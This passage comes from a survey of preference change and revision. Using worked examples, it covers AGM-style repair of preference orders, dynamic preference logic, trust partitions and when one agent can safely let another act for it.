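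One way to do this would be to combine the method with Lang and van der Torre's two orderings. Ana would first reconstruct which states Ben found most plausible when he ordered, then look for rankings of outcomes that would lead him to order what he did. If he believed a was off and ordered c, she would learn that he prefers c to b and d, assuming he thought b and d were available, but nothing about how he ranks a. If several reconstructions were possible, she could record only the preferences that followed from all of them. This would avoid many wrong entries but often leave open how he ranks a and c.

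### When tastes change

In another of Lang and van der Torre's examples, someone grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard and starts to prefer a different one. Neither brand has changed, and the person has learned nothing new about them. In an earlier paper with the same title, Lang and van der Torre (2007) distinguish preferences that change because the agent has changed from those that change because the agent has learned a fact or the world has changed.

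The line between a change in preferences and a change in circumstances depends partly on what we count as part of the world. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. Then she wins ten million dollars, and quality becomes more important to her. If an observer's description of the world includes her bank balance, she has responded to a change in her circumstances; otherwise, her tastes seem to have changed.

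Some economists try to explain all behaviour by assuming that people maximise expected utility with tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* examines this view. In the narrowest of its three models, only new information can change a person's preferences. The second also allows the person's prior beliefs to change, and the third is more general. An observer can often save the narrowest model by inventing a belief that would explain the new choice. But that belief should have other consequences, which Ana can check. If Ben now avoids dish a because he thinks the fish is old, he should also avoid other dishes made with the same fish.

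A real change in preference can be hard to observe. Cadilhac and colleagues follow the smoker from our earlier example, who had to choose between cigarettes and a peaceful life without her friends' nagging. She decides that peace matters more, so she now prefers not to smoke when her life is peaceful, but she would still like a cigarette if her friends are going to nag her anyway. After months without smoking, she comes to dislike it in both cases. As long as her life is peaceful, an observer will see her turn down cigarettes both before and after this second change. To detect it, the observer has to see whether she smokes when her friends are nagging her about something else.

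#### Changes that people see coming

People sometimes foresee that their tastes may change and act with this in mind. An observer who ignores this may be surprised when someone doesn't act on a preference they clearly have. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) argues that the standard way to represent such decisions leaves out something important, and gives two examples.

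In the first case, a traveller is reading a holiday brochure in the evening and badly wants a trip that costs €3,000. He can commit to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the second, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. He thinks their goods aren't worth the €20 they ask, or even the €5 he might bargain them down to. He can decide to ignore them, or listen and risk being talked into buying something.

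In both decisions, the traveller can protect his present preference or take a 50 percent chance that it will reverse. Suppose an outcome he prefers is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0. By his present tastes, protecting the preference is worth 1 and leaving it open is worth 1/2. By the tastes he will have when he chooses, both options are worth 1, because he will get what he then wants. Whichever tastes we use, the figures are the same for the holiday and the market. But many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers, and this seems reasonable.

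Spohn suggests the missing factor is whether the traveller thinks he will be in a better or worse position to decide later. He may be calmer after a night's sleep, but a sales pitch may cloud his judgment. Spohn doesn't claim everyone should see it this way. Someone who is usually too cautious might trust his excitement in the evening more than his doubts the next morning.

Spohn makes the same argument about beliefs. In one case, a patient can take a test before choosing a treatment. In the other, a traveller knows that a train leaves at either 8 or 11, and may forget one of the times overnight unless he writes both down. Each person has a 50 percent chance of becoming certain of one possibility, and Spohn represents both decisions in the same way. The patient should take the test, and the traveller should write down the times.

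These two cases seem easier to separate than the holiday and the market, because we can ask how often the later belief will be true. In Spohn's example, the right choice is worth 2, an unnecessary treatment or a long wait at the station is worth −2, and missing a needed treatment or the train is worth −10. Without the test or the forgetting, the best choice is worth 0 on average. The test raises this to 1, because whenever it makes the patient certain, the patient is right. If the traveller forgets one of the times at random, the value falls to −1 because he may become certain of the wrong time and miss the train. Tastes can't be true or false, so the holiday and the market remain a problem for the standard representation.

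Cadilhac and colleagues reply by adding the missing factor to a CP-net. Their traveller has a general preference for being reasonable over being impulsive, and his other preferences can depend on it. When he wants to be reasonable, he prefers to wait if he currently wants the holiday, and prefers not to listen if he currently doesn't want the hawkers' goods. The preferred action under the CP-net therefore differs between the two cases. If by morning he no longer wants the holiday, he replaces that preference and keeps the one for being reasonable.

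The reply shows that a preference model can represent the difference Spohn points to, but someone still has to supply the judgment that waiting is reasonable and listening to the hawkers isn't. An observer can't infer that judgment from the probabilities and payoffs, so she has to ask the traveller or learn it from how he has handled similar decisions.

This judgment can greatly change the observer's forecast. If the traveller sleeps on the decision to book the holiday, there is a 50 percent chance he will book it. If he ignores the hawkers, he will almost certainly buy nothing, but if he listens, there is an even chance he will buy something. If he leaves the brochure on the table and goes to bed, the fact that he hasn't committed himself is no evidence that the observer was wrong about how much he wanted to go.

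## Repairing the record of preferences

Ana had recorded that Ben prefers dish 1 to dish 2 and dish 2 to dish 3. Now he tells her that he prefers dish 3 to dish 1. She has accepted that one of her entries about him has to change, either because she got it wrong or because his tastes have changed.

If Ana adds "3 over 1", she gets a cycle (3 over 1, 1 over 2, 2 over 3), and no ranking fits. Crossing out "1 over 3" doesn't help, because it follows from "1 over 2" and "2 over 3", so she has to give up one or both of those. Cadilhac and colleagues found this flaw in their earlier rules for conversation, which removed only the comparison that the speaker had directly contradicted. The remaining entries could then imply that an option was better than itself.

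Sven Ove Hansson's *Changes in Preference* (1995) treats this problem the same way as belief revision. An agent who accepts a new preference gives up as few old ones as possible while restoring consistency. Under this principle of minimal change, Ana shouldn't discard both comparisons when discarding one would do, but the principle doesn't determine which one. Counting reversed pairs doesn't settle it either, since the rankings 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 each reverse two of the three pairs in her original ranking. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that any guidance on this choice has to come from outside Hansson's model.

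### Giving comparisons priorities

The missing guidance could be a ranking of the comparisons themselves, as proposed by Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*. They start from a full ranking without ties and distinguish its *direct comparisons*, which are between neighbours, from those that follow by transitivity. Ana can then repair her record in three steps:

1. Accept the new statement, and keep every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle with it.
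2. Take the direct comparisons that are part of a cycle, starting with the highest priority. Add each one unless it would complete a cycle. If several have the same priority, add all of them or none.
3. Continue down to the lowest priority, adding whatever follows by transitivity along the way.

For the three dishes, the result depends entirely on the priorities.

| Higher priority | Ana keeps | Revised record |
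|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 1 over 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 over 3 | 2 over 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Neither | neither | 3 over 1 only |

Haret and Wallner also work through a case with a fourth item at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose Ana's record is 1, 2, 3, 4, and Ben again says he prefers 3 to 1. Ana gives 1 over 2 the highest priority, and gives 2 over 3 and 3 over 4 the same lower priority. Dish 4 isn't part of the cycle, so she starts with 3 over 1 and keeps the other three dishes above 4. She then adds 1 over 2. She skips 2 over 3 because adding it would complete the cycle. Although 3 over 4 has the same priority, it stays because she kept it at the start. The result is 3, 1, 2, 4.

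Ana inferred that Ben prefers 1 and 2 to 4 using "2 over 3", which she has now given up. Haret and Wallner's example questionably keeps both inferences. Under their first postulate, read literally, she can build the new record only from Ben's statement and the old direct comparisons. She would then have 3, 1, 2 in that order, with 4 somewhere below 3. If she has seen Ben turn down dish 4 for each of the others, she should keep it last. Otherwise, it seems safer to leave its place open.

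#### What the postulates require

Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for any method of revising preferences. The first requires the new record to be free of cycles and to contain only the new statement, old direct comparisons and whatever follows from them. This rules out a record that puts 3 above both 1 and 2 but leaves 1 and 2 unranked, because nobody directly said that 3 is better than 2. Ana may include "3 over 2" only if she also keeps "1 over 2", from which it follows. The second postulate requires her to keep everything outside the cycle, so if there is no conflict, she just adds the new statement.

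The last two postulates require Ana to choose consistently from one revision to the next. Suppose the record is 1, 2, 3, 4 and Ben says that he prefers 4 to 1. Ana has to give up at least one of the three direct comparisons, and she keeps only 1 over 2. If Ben had also confirmed that he prefers 3 to 4, she would have had to choose between 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. Since she kept 1 over 2 and gave up 2 over 3 in the first case, she should do the same in the second.

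Haret and Wallner prove a representation theorem showing that a method satisfies these four postulates if and only if it is equivalent to following the procedure with some ranking of the direct comparisons. (The last two postulates apply only under a condition on combined statements, which we discuss below.) We can also recover the ranking from the revisions. To find out whether a method ranks "1 over 2" or "3 over 4" higher, we revise the order 1, 2, 3, 4 by "2 over 3 and 4 over 1" and see which of the two comparisons survives.

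The theorem doesn't specify what Ana's priorities should be. Two observers could start with the same record, hear the same statement and end up with 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1. They would disagree about Ben's favourite dish, and both would satisfy every postulate.

### Giving up dependent preferences first

Cadilhac and colleagues base their priorities on the structure of a CP-net. They give each preference a *surrender value*, which is 0 if the preference depends on no other feature and otherwise one more than the highest value among the features it depends on. An observer repairs the CP-net by changing as few entries as possible. If several repairs change the same number, she chooses the one that changes preferences with higher surrender values. If they still tie, she keeps only what the best repairs have in common.

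In Ana's case, both comparisons are in the same table and have a surrender value of 0. She could give up either one, and the two repairs share only the new statement. So she keeps only 3 over 1, as she would under Haret and Wallner's procedure with equal priorities.

The results can differ when one preference depends on another. Our traveller to Hong Kong prefers day flights to night flights and, at night, nonstop flights to those with a stop. So she ranks three flights in this order: a nonstop day flight (1), a nonstop night flight (2) and a night flight with a stop (3). Suppose she now says that she prefers 3 to 1. If we apply the same priorities to this conflict between whole flights, we keep her preference for day over night and reverse her preference about stops at night, because the second depends on the first. Her new ranking is 3, 1, 2. The travel agent has to note the new statement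 beside the tables, because they directly compare only flights that differ in one feature.

This rule is based on the idea that people are more attached to preferences that depend on fewer things. That is plausible as a default, but the traveller may care little about when she flies and be terrified of an extra landing in the dark. The graph shows which preferences depend on which, but not how strongly she holds them.

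#### What Ana loses

If Ana uses unequal priorities, she keeps a full ranking and can still predict Ben's choice from any menu. But she accepts a comparison he never stated. Moving to 3, 1, 2 also reverses her old entry about 2 and 3. If his true ranking is 2, 3, 1, she is now wrong about two of the three pairs.

If she keeps only 3 over 1, she avoids these mistakes but can no longer predict what he will choose between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. Three rankings fit: 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 2, 1. The last reverses everything she had recorded, although the conflict shows only that at least one of her two direct comparisons is wrong.

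She can keep more of her information by listing completions. If she is confident that only one comparison is wrong, she can keep the rankings 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 and discard 3, 2, 1. A partial order can't record exactly this, because the two rankings she keeps share only the comparison 3 over 1, which 3, 2, 1 also satisfies. When there are only a few dishes, a list of rankings is therefore a better record of an unresolved conflict than a partial order.

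### Starting from the reason for the change

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote a founding work of preference logic in 1963. He deliberately set aside both the reasons for preferences and changes in them, as Liu (2008) notes in *Changing for the Better*. *Dynamic preference logic* studies these changes, and much of it also deals with reasons. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu describe an approach that starts with a property that has become important, whereas Haret and Wallner start with a new comparison.

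One operation, the *radical upgrade*, moves every option that has a given property above every option that lacks it and keeps the order within each group. If only dish 3 is vegetarian and Ben gives up meat, dish 3 moves to the top of Ana's record and dish 1 stays above dish 2, so the new order is 3, 1, 2. This operation can't create a cycle, so Ana doesn't need priorities.

A milder operation, called a *suggestion*, only cancels preferences for options without the property over options that have it. Ana would keep Ben's preference for 1 over 2 and leave 3 unranked against both. This might work if Ben were only thinking about eating less meat, but it is too weak here because it doesn't rank 3 above 1.

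Van Benthem and Liu give a complete set of axioms for reasoning about suggestions. Ana can use them to work out what will be true after a suggestion from what was true before it. For example, the only dishes at least as good as dish 3 after the suggestion are vegetarian dishes that were already at least as good.

To use a radical upgrade, Ana has to know which property matters, and she can't learn that from "I prefer 3 to 1." If Ben prefers 3 because it is the only vegetarian dish, she gets 3, 1, 2. If he is avoiding fried food and only dish 1 is fried, dishes 2 and 3 both move above it, and she gets 2, 3, 1. These are the two repairs she had to choose between before. If she doesn't know which comparison to give up, she can ask Ben why he prefers 3.

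### Priorities for someone else's preferences

When Ben revises his own preferences, he can decide which to keep by how much each one matters to him. Ana is revising a record of Ben's preferences, so she also has to consider how good her evidence is. If her record was wrong all along, she should give up the least reliable entry. If Ben's tastes have changed, she needs to know which of his old preferences he still holds.

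Suppose the record was wrong. Ana had given the entry "1 over 2" a 95 percent chance of being right because she has often seen Ben choose 1 over 2. She had given "2 over 3" an 80 percent chance, based on a passing remark. We assume that errors in the two entries are independent and that, before Ana learns how Ben ranks 1 and 3, either order is equally likely wherever the entries leave it open. Once she learns that Ben prefers 3 to 1, the probabilities are 76 percent for the order 3, 1, 2, 16 percent for 2, 3, 1 and 8 percent for 3, 2, 1. She should give the entry "1 over 2" priority, but it still has a 24 percent chance of being wrong.

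If Ben's tastes have changed, Ana could try to learn his priorities from how he changed his mind before. Haret and Wallner's theorem is of limited help with this, because it concerns different revisions of the same starting ranking. People rarely go back to an old ranking and revise it in a different way, so Ana would have to assume that Ben's priorities stay similar as his ranking changes.

The wording of Ben's statements can also suggest priorities. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) gives precedence to the more specific of two conflicting statements. If Ben says that he prefers fish to meat but steak to sardines, Ana can keep the general statement and add an exception for steak and sardines. If she also knows that he prefers lamb to steak, there is still a cycle, because the general statement puts sardines above lamb. The same principle suggests that she should drop the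 preference for sardines over lamb, which she only inferred from the general statement. The resulting order, from most to least preferred, is lamb, steak, sardines.

If she can, Ana should ask Ben whether he still prefers 1 to 2. If he says yes, his ranking must be 3, 1, 2. If he says no, she also needs to ask whether he prefers 2 to 3.

### Options that weren't in the record

A new statement may be about something that Ana has never recorded. The diner in Cadilhac and colleagues' turmeric example starts out preferring fish to soup and coffee to tea. The effect of a discovery on these old preferences depends on how it is related to them:

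- **Chocolate:** The diner discovers that she likes it, and this has nothing to do with her other preferences. The observer adds a table and leaves the rest alone.
- **Wine:** She prefers white with fish and red with soup. The new preference depends on an old one, so the old tables still don't change.
- **Turmeric:** She now prefers soup to fish whenever turmeric is available. An old preference has come to depend on a new feature, so the observer has to split the old entry in two.

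After the split, the diner prefers soup when there is turmeric and fish when there isn't. The observer has given up "fish over soup" only for the new case, and she still applies it to the meals on which she based it. If the diner had started to prefer soup whether or not there was turmeric, the observer wouldn't need a new condition and would simply reverse the old entry.

Updating never raises the probability of a type that isn't on the observer's list. Here a list fixed at the start can't include the right type, because each type ranks only the outcomes the observer has thought of, and she hasn't yet thought of soup with turmeric as a separate outcome. She could add a type called "none of these", and its probability could rise, but she couldn't use it to predict what the diner will order.

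Making a longer list doesn't always avoid this. In *The Settlers of Catan*, a player can offer wood for clay now and promise wheat later, on condition that the other player doesn't block her. Players can add any conditions they like to a trade, and they don't know which trades their opponents are considering.

Cadilhac and colleagues criticise some logical models of preference change because they require the modeller to know every possibility in advance. The objection is strong for Catan, but it matters less when only the other agent is unaware of some of them. A cook who knows about turmeric can list types of diner who would and wouldn't like it, even if the diner has never heard of it.

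### What carries over from belief revision

Ana has so far accepted a single new statement without question. Researchers in belief revision have recently studied agents that doubt what they hear, revise several times or learn several things at once. They proved their results for beliefs, using plausibility orderings of possible states.

Ana can apply these results to her record by treating it as a set of beliefs about Ben. The states are then his six possible rankings of the three dishes, ordered by how plausible she finds them, and "Ben prefers 3 to 1" is news about which state is actual. In the logic these researchers use, three yes-or-no facts about the pairs give eight combinations, two of which are cycles, so she has to rank those two as the least plausible. This translation covers what Ana believes about Ben, but it doesn't show that Ben changes his own preferences in the same way,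 or that the results hold for a procedure that adds and removes comparisons. Haret and Wallner warn that such transfers are far from straightforward, because preferences have to be transitive.

#### Whether to accept the statement

All the methods above assume that Ana accepts what Ben says. Booth and Varzinczak study agents who may not accept what they are told. In their example, someone hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. They ignore the claim or set it aside for later, but accept it once they learn that the King visited a local school.

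Booth and Varzinczak give each possible state a lower rank and an upper rank. When news arrives, the agent considers only the states in which it is true and finds the smallest upper rank among them. The agent then believes that the actual state is one of those whose lower rank is no higher than this number. If no state qualifies, the agent rejects the news.

Suppose Ben has a nut allergy and dish 3 contains nuts. Ana then hears that he prefers dish 3 to dish 1. In one possible state, he prefers it despite the allergy, and she gives this state a lower rank of 3 and an upper rank of 1. In another, he prefers it because he has outgrown the allergy, and both ranks are 2. Both lower ranks exceed the smallest upper rank, which is 1, so neither state qualifies and she doesn't accept the statement. If she also hears that he has outgrown the allergy, only the second state fits what she has heard.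 Its lower rank equals its upper rank, so she accepts both pieces of news.

This captures something missing from the standard theory, in which an agent always accepts consistent news. It applies directly to Ana's beliefs about Ben. But she has to supply the ranks herself, so she can't use it to work out which of his statements to doubt.

#### Revising more than once

The best-known rules for repeated revision come from a 1997 paper by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under these rules, news doesn't change the order of two states if it is true in both or false in both, and a state in which it is true never drops relative to one in which it is false. Many methods satisfy these rules, so agents that start with the same beliefs and receive the same news can still end up disagreeing. This can be a problem if they have to stay in agreement. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*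 (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic-control systems.

They discuss a case in which the result is unique. If the old beliefs, the new information and the result must all be complete orderings, possibly with ties, the agent follows the new ordering and uses the old one to break ties. The proof relies only on the orderings being complete and transitive, so it also applies to preferences. Suppose Ana's record ties dishes 1 and 2 at the top, with 3 and 4 tied below them. If Ben's new ranking ties 2 and 4 above 1 and 3, which are also tied, the result is 2, 4, 1, 3. This is reasonable if he didn't mean to compare 2 with 4, but wrong if he meant that he now likes them equally.

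The result doesn't cover our original conflict, because "3 over 1" isn't a complete ranking. Ana would first have to decide where to put dish 2. She gets 2, 3, 1 if she puts it level with 3, 3, 2, 1 if she puts it between 3 and 1, and 3, 1, 2 if she puts it level with 1. Meng and colleagues also prove uniqueness for beliefs when the new information is incomplete, using orderings of sets of states and some further postulates. To use their result, Ana would have to say how believable she initially found Ben's possible rankings.

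Haret and Wallner's procedure is harder to repeat because it needs a full ranking to start with but doesn't always produce one. If Ana gives both comparisons equal priority, she ends up with only 3 over 1. Strict priorities guarantee a full ranking when Ben makes one statement at a time, but not when he makes two at once. Suppose the record is 1, 2, 3, 4, and he says that he prefers 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. If Ana's priorities are 1 over 2, then 3 over 4, then 2 over 3, she puts 3 first and 2 last but can't rank 1 against 4.

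She also needs new priorities after each repair. Suppose she has moved from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 1, 2, and Ben now says that he prefers 2 to 3. If she gives priority to the preference for 3 over 1, which he told her last time, she gets 2, 3, 1. If she gives priority to the preference for 1 over 2, she returns to her original record and contradicts what he told her last time. Unless he has withdrawn that statement, the first repair seems better.

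#### Several statements at once

An agent that learns two things together can treat them as one statement joined by "and". Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, accept this for the agent's immediate beliefs but show that it can lead to the wrong beliefs when the agent later learns something new. Suppose someone learns that both the adder and the multiplier in a circuit work, and then that the multiplier doesn't. They should normally still believe that the adder works. But if they stored the original news as a single statement, the new information contradicts it, and under Darwiche and Pearl's rules they also stop believing that the adder works.

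Chandler and Booth instead revise the original plausibility ordering separately by each statement and then merge the results. In one version, the most plausible states from each ordering form the top level of the merged ordering, the most plausible remaining states from each form the next level, and so on. A final revision ensures that the agent accepts all the statements. This method lets the agent keep the belief about the adder but doesn't require it, which is important because somebody may have made sure that the two parts work or fail together.

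The same applies to Ana's beliefs about Ben. If he tells her that he prefers 3 to 1 and tea to coffee, and later takes back the part about tea, she should normally still believe that he prefers 3 to 1. But if he gave both answers while reading from someone else's order, she should doubt both.

For preferences themselves, Haret and Wallner found a different difficulty with combined statements. Suppose the record ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4, and Ana most wants to keep 1 over 2, then 2 over 3, then 3 over 4. If Ben says only that he prefers 4 to 1, she keeps the first two comparisons and drops 3 over 4, which gives 4, 1, 2, 3. If he also says that he prefers 3 to 1, she can't keep both 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. She drops 2 over 3, which lets her keep 3 over 4 and gives 3, 4, 1, 2. Haret and Wallner prove that the last two of their postulates are guaranteed to hold only when an additional statement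 doesn't interfere in this way.

The order in which Ana hears the statements therefore matters. If she repairs her record after the first and then repairs the result after the second, with 1 over 2 still taking priority, she gets 4, 3, 1, 2. This ranks 4 above 3, although Ben never said so and her original record had 3 above 4, which is consistent with both of his new statements. She can avoid this by keeping the original record and, each time Ben tells her something new, repairing it with all his new statements together.

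## Deciding whether to let the other agent act for you

So far, Ana has used what she knows about Ben to choose her own actions. Sometimes an observer has to decide instead whether to let another agent choose for her. That decision depends on both the agent's preferences and what the agent can tell about the situation, since an agent who wants exactly what she wants can still make a mistake.

### Trusting what someone knows

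People often trust someone on one subject but not on another. In *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision*, Hunter and Booth (2015) give the example of a doctor who examines a patient's throat and diagnoses a viral infection, then adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace isn't a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis but has little reason to believe the remark about the jewel.

Hunter and Booth represent this with a *trust partition*, which sorts the possible states of the world into groups. If two states are in the same group, the patient doesn't trust the doctor to tell them apart. There are four states, because the patient may be sick or healthy and the jewel may be a diamond or not. The patient's partition for the doctor puts the two sick states in one group and the two healthy ones in another. A partition for a jeweller would group the states by whether the jewel is a diamond.

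When the doctor says something, the patient takes every state in which it is true, adds all the other states from the same groups, and then believes the most plausible state in this larger set. Suppose the patient starts out thinking it most plausible that they are healthy and own a diamond, and least plausible that they are sick and don't own one. The doctor says that the patient is sick and the jewel is not a diamond, which is true only in the least plausible state. That state's group also contains the more plausible state in which the patient is sick and the jewel is a diamond, so the patient accepts the diagnosis but still believes the jewel is a diamond.

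The patient believes everything the doctor says if every state has its own group, and learns nothing if all the states are in one group. Hunter and Booth's own example contradicts their claim that a report from a more broadly trusted source leads to all the beliefs that the same report from a less trusted source would, and possibly more. If a stranger whom the patient doesn't trust at all says "you're sick", the patient still believes that they are healthy, but if the doctor says it, they give up that belief. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018), a longer version of the same work, omits the claim.

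A trust partition describes the patient's opinion of the doctor, and that opinion may be wrong. The doctor may be an expert on diamonds.

### From trust in knowledge to trust in action

*A Logical Approach to Promoting Trust over Knowledge to Trust over Action* (Hunter, 2016) uses trust partitions to work out when one agent can let another act on its behalf. In the main example, Alice and Betty have a snack that may be candy or yogurt, and Alice has to decide whether to let Betty choose between eating it with her fingers and using a spoon. If Betty eats yogurt with her fingers, Alice has to clean up the mess.

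Hunter assumes that Alice knows how Betty ranks outcomes, and compares two sets of rankings:

- Alice's *preference structure* has one ranking of the actions for each state she thinks possible. She ranks the actions by what they would lead to in that state.
- Her *trust structure* for Betty has Betty's rankings of the actions in those states, and also in any state that Alice doesn't trust Betty to tell apart from one of them.

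Suppose the snack is yogurt, but Alice doesn't trust Betty to tell yogurt from candy. The trust structure then includes how Betty would rank the actions if the snack were candy, because she may think it is. Betty's rankings *support* Alice's if every action Betty might put first is also among the best available actions for Alice. In that case, Alice can let Betty choose.

Hunter's three propositions about support all need some adjustment. According to Proposition 1, support holds whenever the two structures are identical. But a set of rankings doesn't record which ranking belongs to which state. Suppose Alice wants Betty to carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home when it's dry, while Betty wants to do the reverse. Both structures contain the same two rankings, so they are identical, but Betty always does the opposite of what Alice wants.

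By Proposition 2, if Alice trusts Betty to tell every state apart, support holds if and only if they give the same ranking to the outcomes they can reach. This condition is stricter than Alice needs, since only Betty's top choice matters. If Alice ranks three outcomes as 1, 2, 3 and Betty ranks them as 1, 3, 2, Betty will still choose what Alice wants.

In Proposition 3, Alice doesn't trust Betty to tell any states apart. Support then holds if and only if the outcomes Betty likes best of all are the ones Alice likes best among those they can reach. But a shared goal isn't enough if Betty doesn't know how to achieve it. Suppose both care only about avoiding a mess, and Alice thinks the snack could be candy or yogurt. Betty may mistake yogurt for candy and use her fingers.

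We can avoid these problems by checking one state at a time. For each state that Alice thinks possible, we find the states she doesn't trust Betty to tell apart from it, and then the actions Betty might choose if she thought she was in any of them. Alice can let Betty choose if all these actions are among Alice's best in the real state.

#### When Alice knows only part of Betty's ranking

Hunter notes that Alice may have only partial information about Betty's preferences and says this "would not require a significant change" to the approach, but doesn't work out the details. We extend the approach in the natural way, by requiring support under every completion, meaning every full ranking that fits what Alice knows about Betty's preferences.

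The method stays much the same. Alice can find Betty's possible choices in each state by crossing out actions, as Ana did with Ben's menu, and every remaining action must be acceptable to Alice. Learning more about Betty's ranking can only shorten this list, so it never turns a decision to let Betty act into a refusal.

However, the answers can change a great deal. To show this, we have to change the snack example slightly. Hunter's actions specify both the snack and the utensil, such as "eat candy with fingers", so Betty couldn't carry out an action meant for candy if the snack was really yogurt. We instead use the actions "fingers" and "spoon", which work with either snack. We also suppose that Alice knows what the snack is, and that mess is the only thing Betty might care about.

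| Snack | What Alice knows about Betty | Betty's possible choices | Can Betty choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | nothing | fingers, spoon | yes |
| Yogurt | nothing | fingers, spoon | no |
| Yogurt | she dislikes mess | fingers, spoon | no |
| Yogurt | she can tell yogurt from candy | fingers, spoon | no |
| Yogurt | both of these facts | spoon | yes |
| Yogurt, fingers not an option | nothing | spoon | yes |

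With candy, Alice can trust Betty whatever Betty wants, because neither action makes a mess. With yogurt, Alice can trust Betty only if Betty both dislikes mess and can recognise yogurt. If Betty dislikes mess but can't recognise yogurt, she may mistake it for candy and use her fingers. If she can recognise it but likes mess, she will use her fingers on purpose.

If Alice can take away the option of using fingers, she doesn't need to know whether Betty dislikes mess or recognises yogurt. But she has to remove the right option. If the spoons are all in the dishwasher, Betty will make a mess even if both are true.

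Hunter's remark is therefore right about the method but too optimistic about how often Alice will let Betty act. If Alice knows Betty's full ranking, she refuses only if Betty's preferences or knowledge would allow a bad choice, but if she knows only part of it, she also refuses because of preferences that Betty may not have.

#### When Betty is unsure

The test assumes that Betty acts as if she were certain of one particular state. Someone who is unsure may choose an action that isn't best in any state. Suppose Alice is paying for Betty's journey and doesn't mind which of two trains she takes, because they cost the same. One train is delayed. If Betty knew which, she would take the other, so letting her decide passes the test. But she doesn't know, so she takes a taxi at Alice's expense. To foresee this, Alice has to consider what Betty might believe as well as which states Betty might confuse.

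Hunter's model also starts from Alice's own beliefs about the world, although Betty may have been told something different. Hunter notes that a richer logic could represent Alice's beliefs about Betty's beliefs, but avoids it because the computations would take too long in practical security problems. Partial knowledge of Betty's beliefs therefore seems to require a larger change to the model than partial knowledge of her preferences.

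### Accepting some risk

Requiring support under every completion means refusing whenever a bad choice is possible, however unlikely. Alice could compare expected utilities instead. Suppose the snack is yogurt and a mess would lower Alice's utility by 10. Supervising Betty would lower it by 2 and always prevent a mess. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Betty dislikes mess. If Betty does, there is a 5 percent chance that she won't notice the snack is yogurt, and then she uses her fingers half the time. If Betty doesn't dislike mess, she always uses her fingers.

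The chance of a mess is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 12.25 percent. Letting Betty choose therefore costs Alice 1.225 on average, which is less than the cost of supervising her. Alice should let Betty choose if she goes by expected cost, even though letting her choose fails the every-completion test.

Alice's estimate doesn't have to be exact, because with these costs she should let Betty choose as long as the chance that Betty dislikes mess is above about 82 percent. If Alice could find out for free whether Betty dislikes mess, she would supervise only when necessary, and her average cost would fall to 0.425. Telling Betty that the snack is yogurt would lower it only to 1. Removing the option of eating with fingers would save Alice the full 1.225, so she should do it if it costs less than that.

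#### Which test suits which stakes

If a mess cost only 1, Alice should let Betty choose without estimating any probabilities, because even the worst result would cost less than supervising her. The every-completion test would still rule this out, because it depends only on whether Betty might make a choice that isn't the best for Alice, not on how much worse that choice would be. Expected cost is the more sensible guide for everyday decisions.

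Now suppose the bowl contains a dangerous chemical, and a spill means a loss of 10,000. Letting Betty handle it is worthwhile only if the chance of a spill is below 1 in 5,000. Alice can't reliably estimate such a small chance from experience, because she would have to watch about 15,000 attempts without a spill to be 95 percent confident that it was that low. The stricter test has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on this estimate.

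Hunter defends this strictness by arguing that letting someone act for you requires a strong guarantee of safety, and that the strongest guarantee is a formal proof that they will always choose in line with your preferences. This fits the security protocols Hunter applies the model to. For example, a trusted third party that hands out encryption keys is safe if it would send exactly the messages that the participant it represents would have sent.

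But a proof is only as reliable as the premises Alice puts into it. If she is 99 percent sure that Betty dislikes spills and 99 percent sure that Betty can recognise the chemical, the chance that at least one of these beliefs is false may be as high as 2 percent, a hundred times the risk she can accept. When the stakes are this high, sealing the container is better than relying on what she knows about Betty.

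#### Ability and willingness

Huang and colleagues also distinguish *competence trust*, which is about whether the other agent is able to do something, from *disposition trust*, which is about whether it is willing. In the earlier investment game, Alice starts with $10. If she gives it to Bob, he can share the proceeds, leaving her with $20, or keep them, leaving her with nothing.

Huang and colleagues measure competence trust by the intention, among all those Bob is allowed to form, that would give Alice the best chance of getting what she wants. He could decide to share, so she can trust his competence completely. They measure disposition trust by the worst intention he might actually form. If he might decide to keep the money, disposition trust is zero, even if Alice thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he will share.

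They also describe an alternative in which Alice weights Bob's possible intentions by how likely she thinks they are. Her disposition trust is then 0.7, and investing is worth 0.7 × $20 = $14 to her on average, compared with the $10 she has now. The two versions give different results for the same reason as our two tests for Betty, because the stricter version depends on whether Bob could let Alice down and the alternative depends on how likely he is to do so.

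### When the other agent knows more than you

All Alice stood to gain by letting Betty choose the snack was not having to supervise her. But people often let others decide because the others know more. Such an expert only has to choose better than we would, so requiring the best action every time is too strict.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that we can put in terms of tickets. Someone will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't know the price. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. A forecaster wants what she wants but is too cautious. He gives a 60 percent chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40 percent whenever it isn't.

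If the price is between 40 and 60 cents, the forecaster buys the ticket only when it is going to rain, which is ideal. Below 40 cents he always buys, and above 60 cents he never does, just as she would. So she should let him decide, whatever the price turns out to be. Our state-by-state test would reject him, because he turns down a 90-cent ticket even when it is certain to pay $1.

Letting someone make every decision for you is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that it makes sense only if learning the other agent's beliefs and values would lead you to share its preferences between actions. The cautious forecaster fails this condition because the observer would still disagree with him about the 90-cent ticket. An observer can therefore trust someone with one kind of decision long before she can trust them with every kind.

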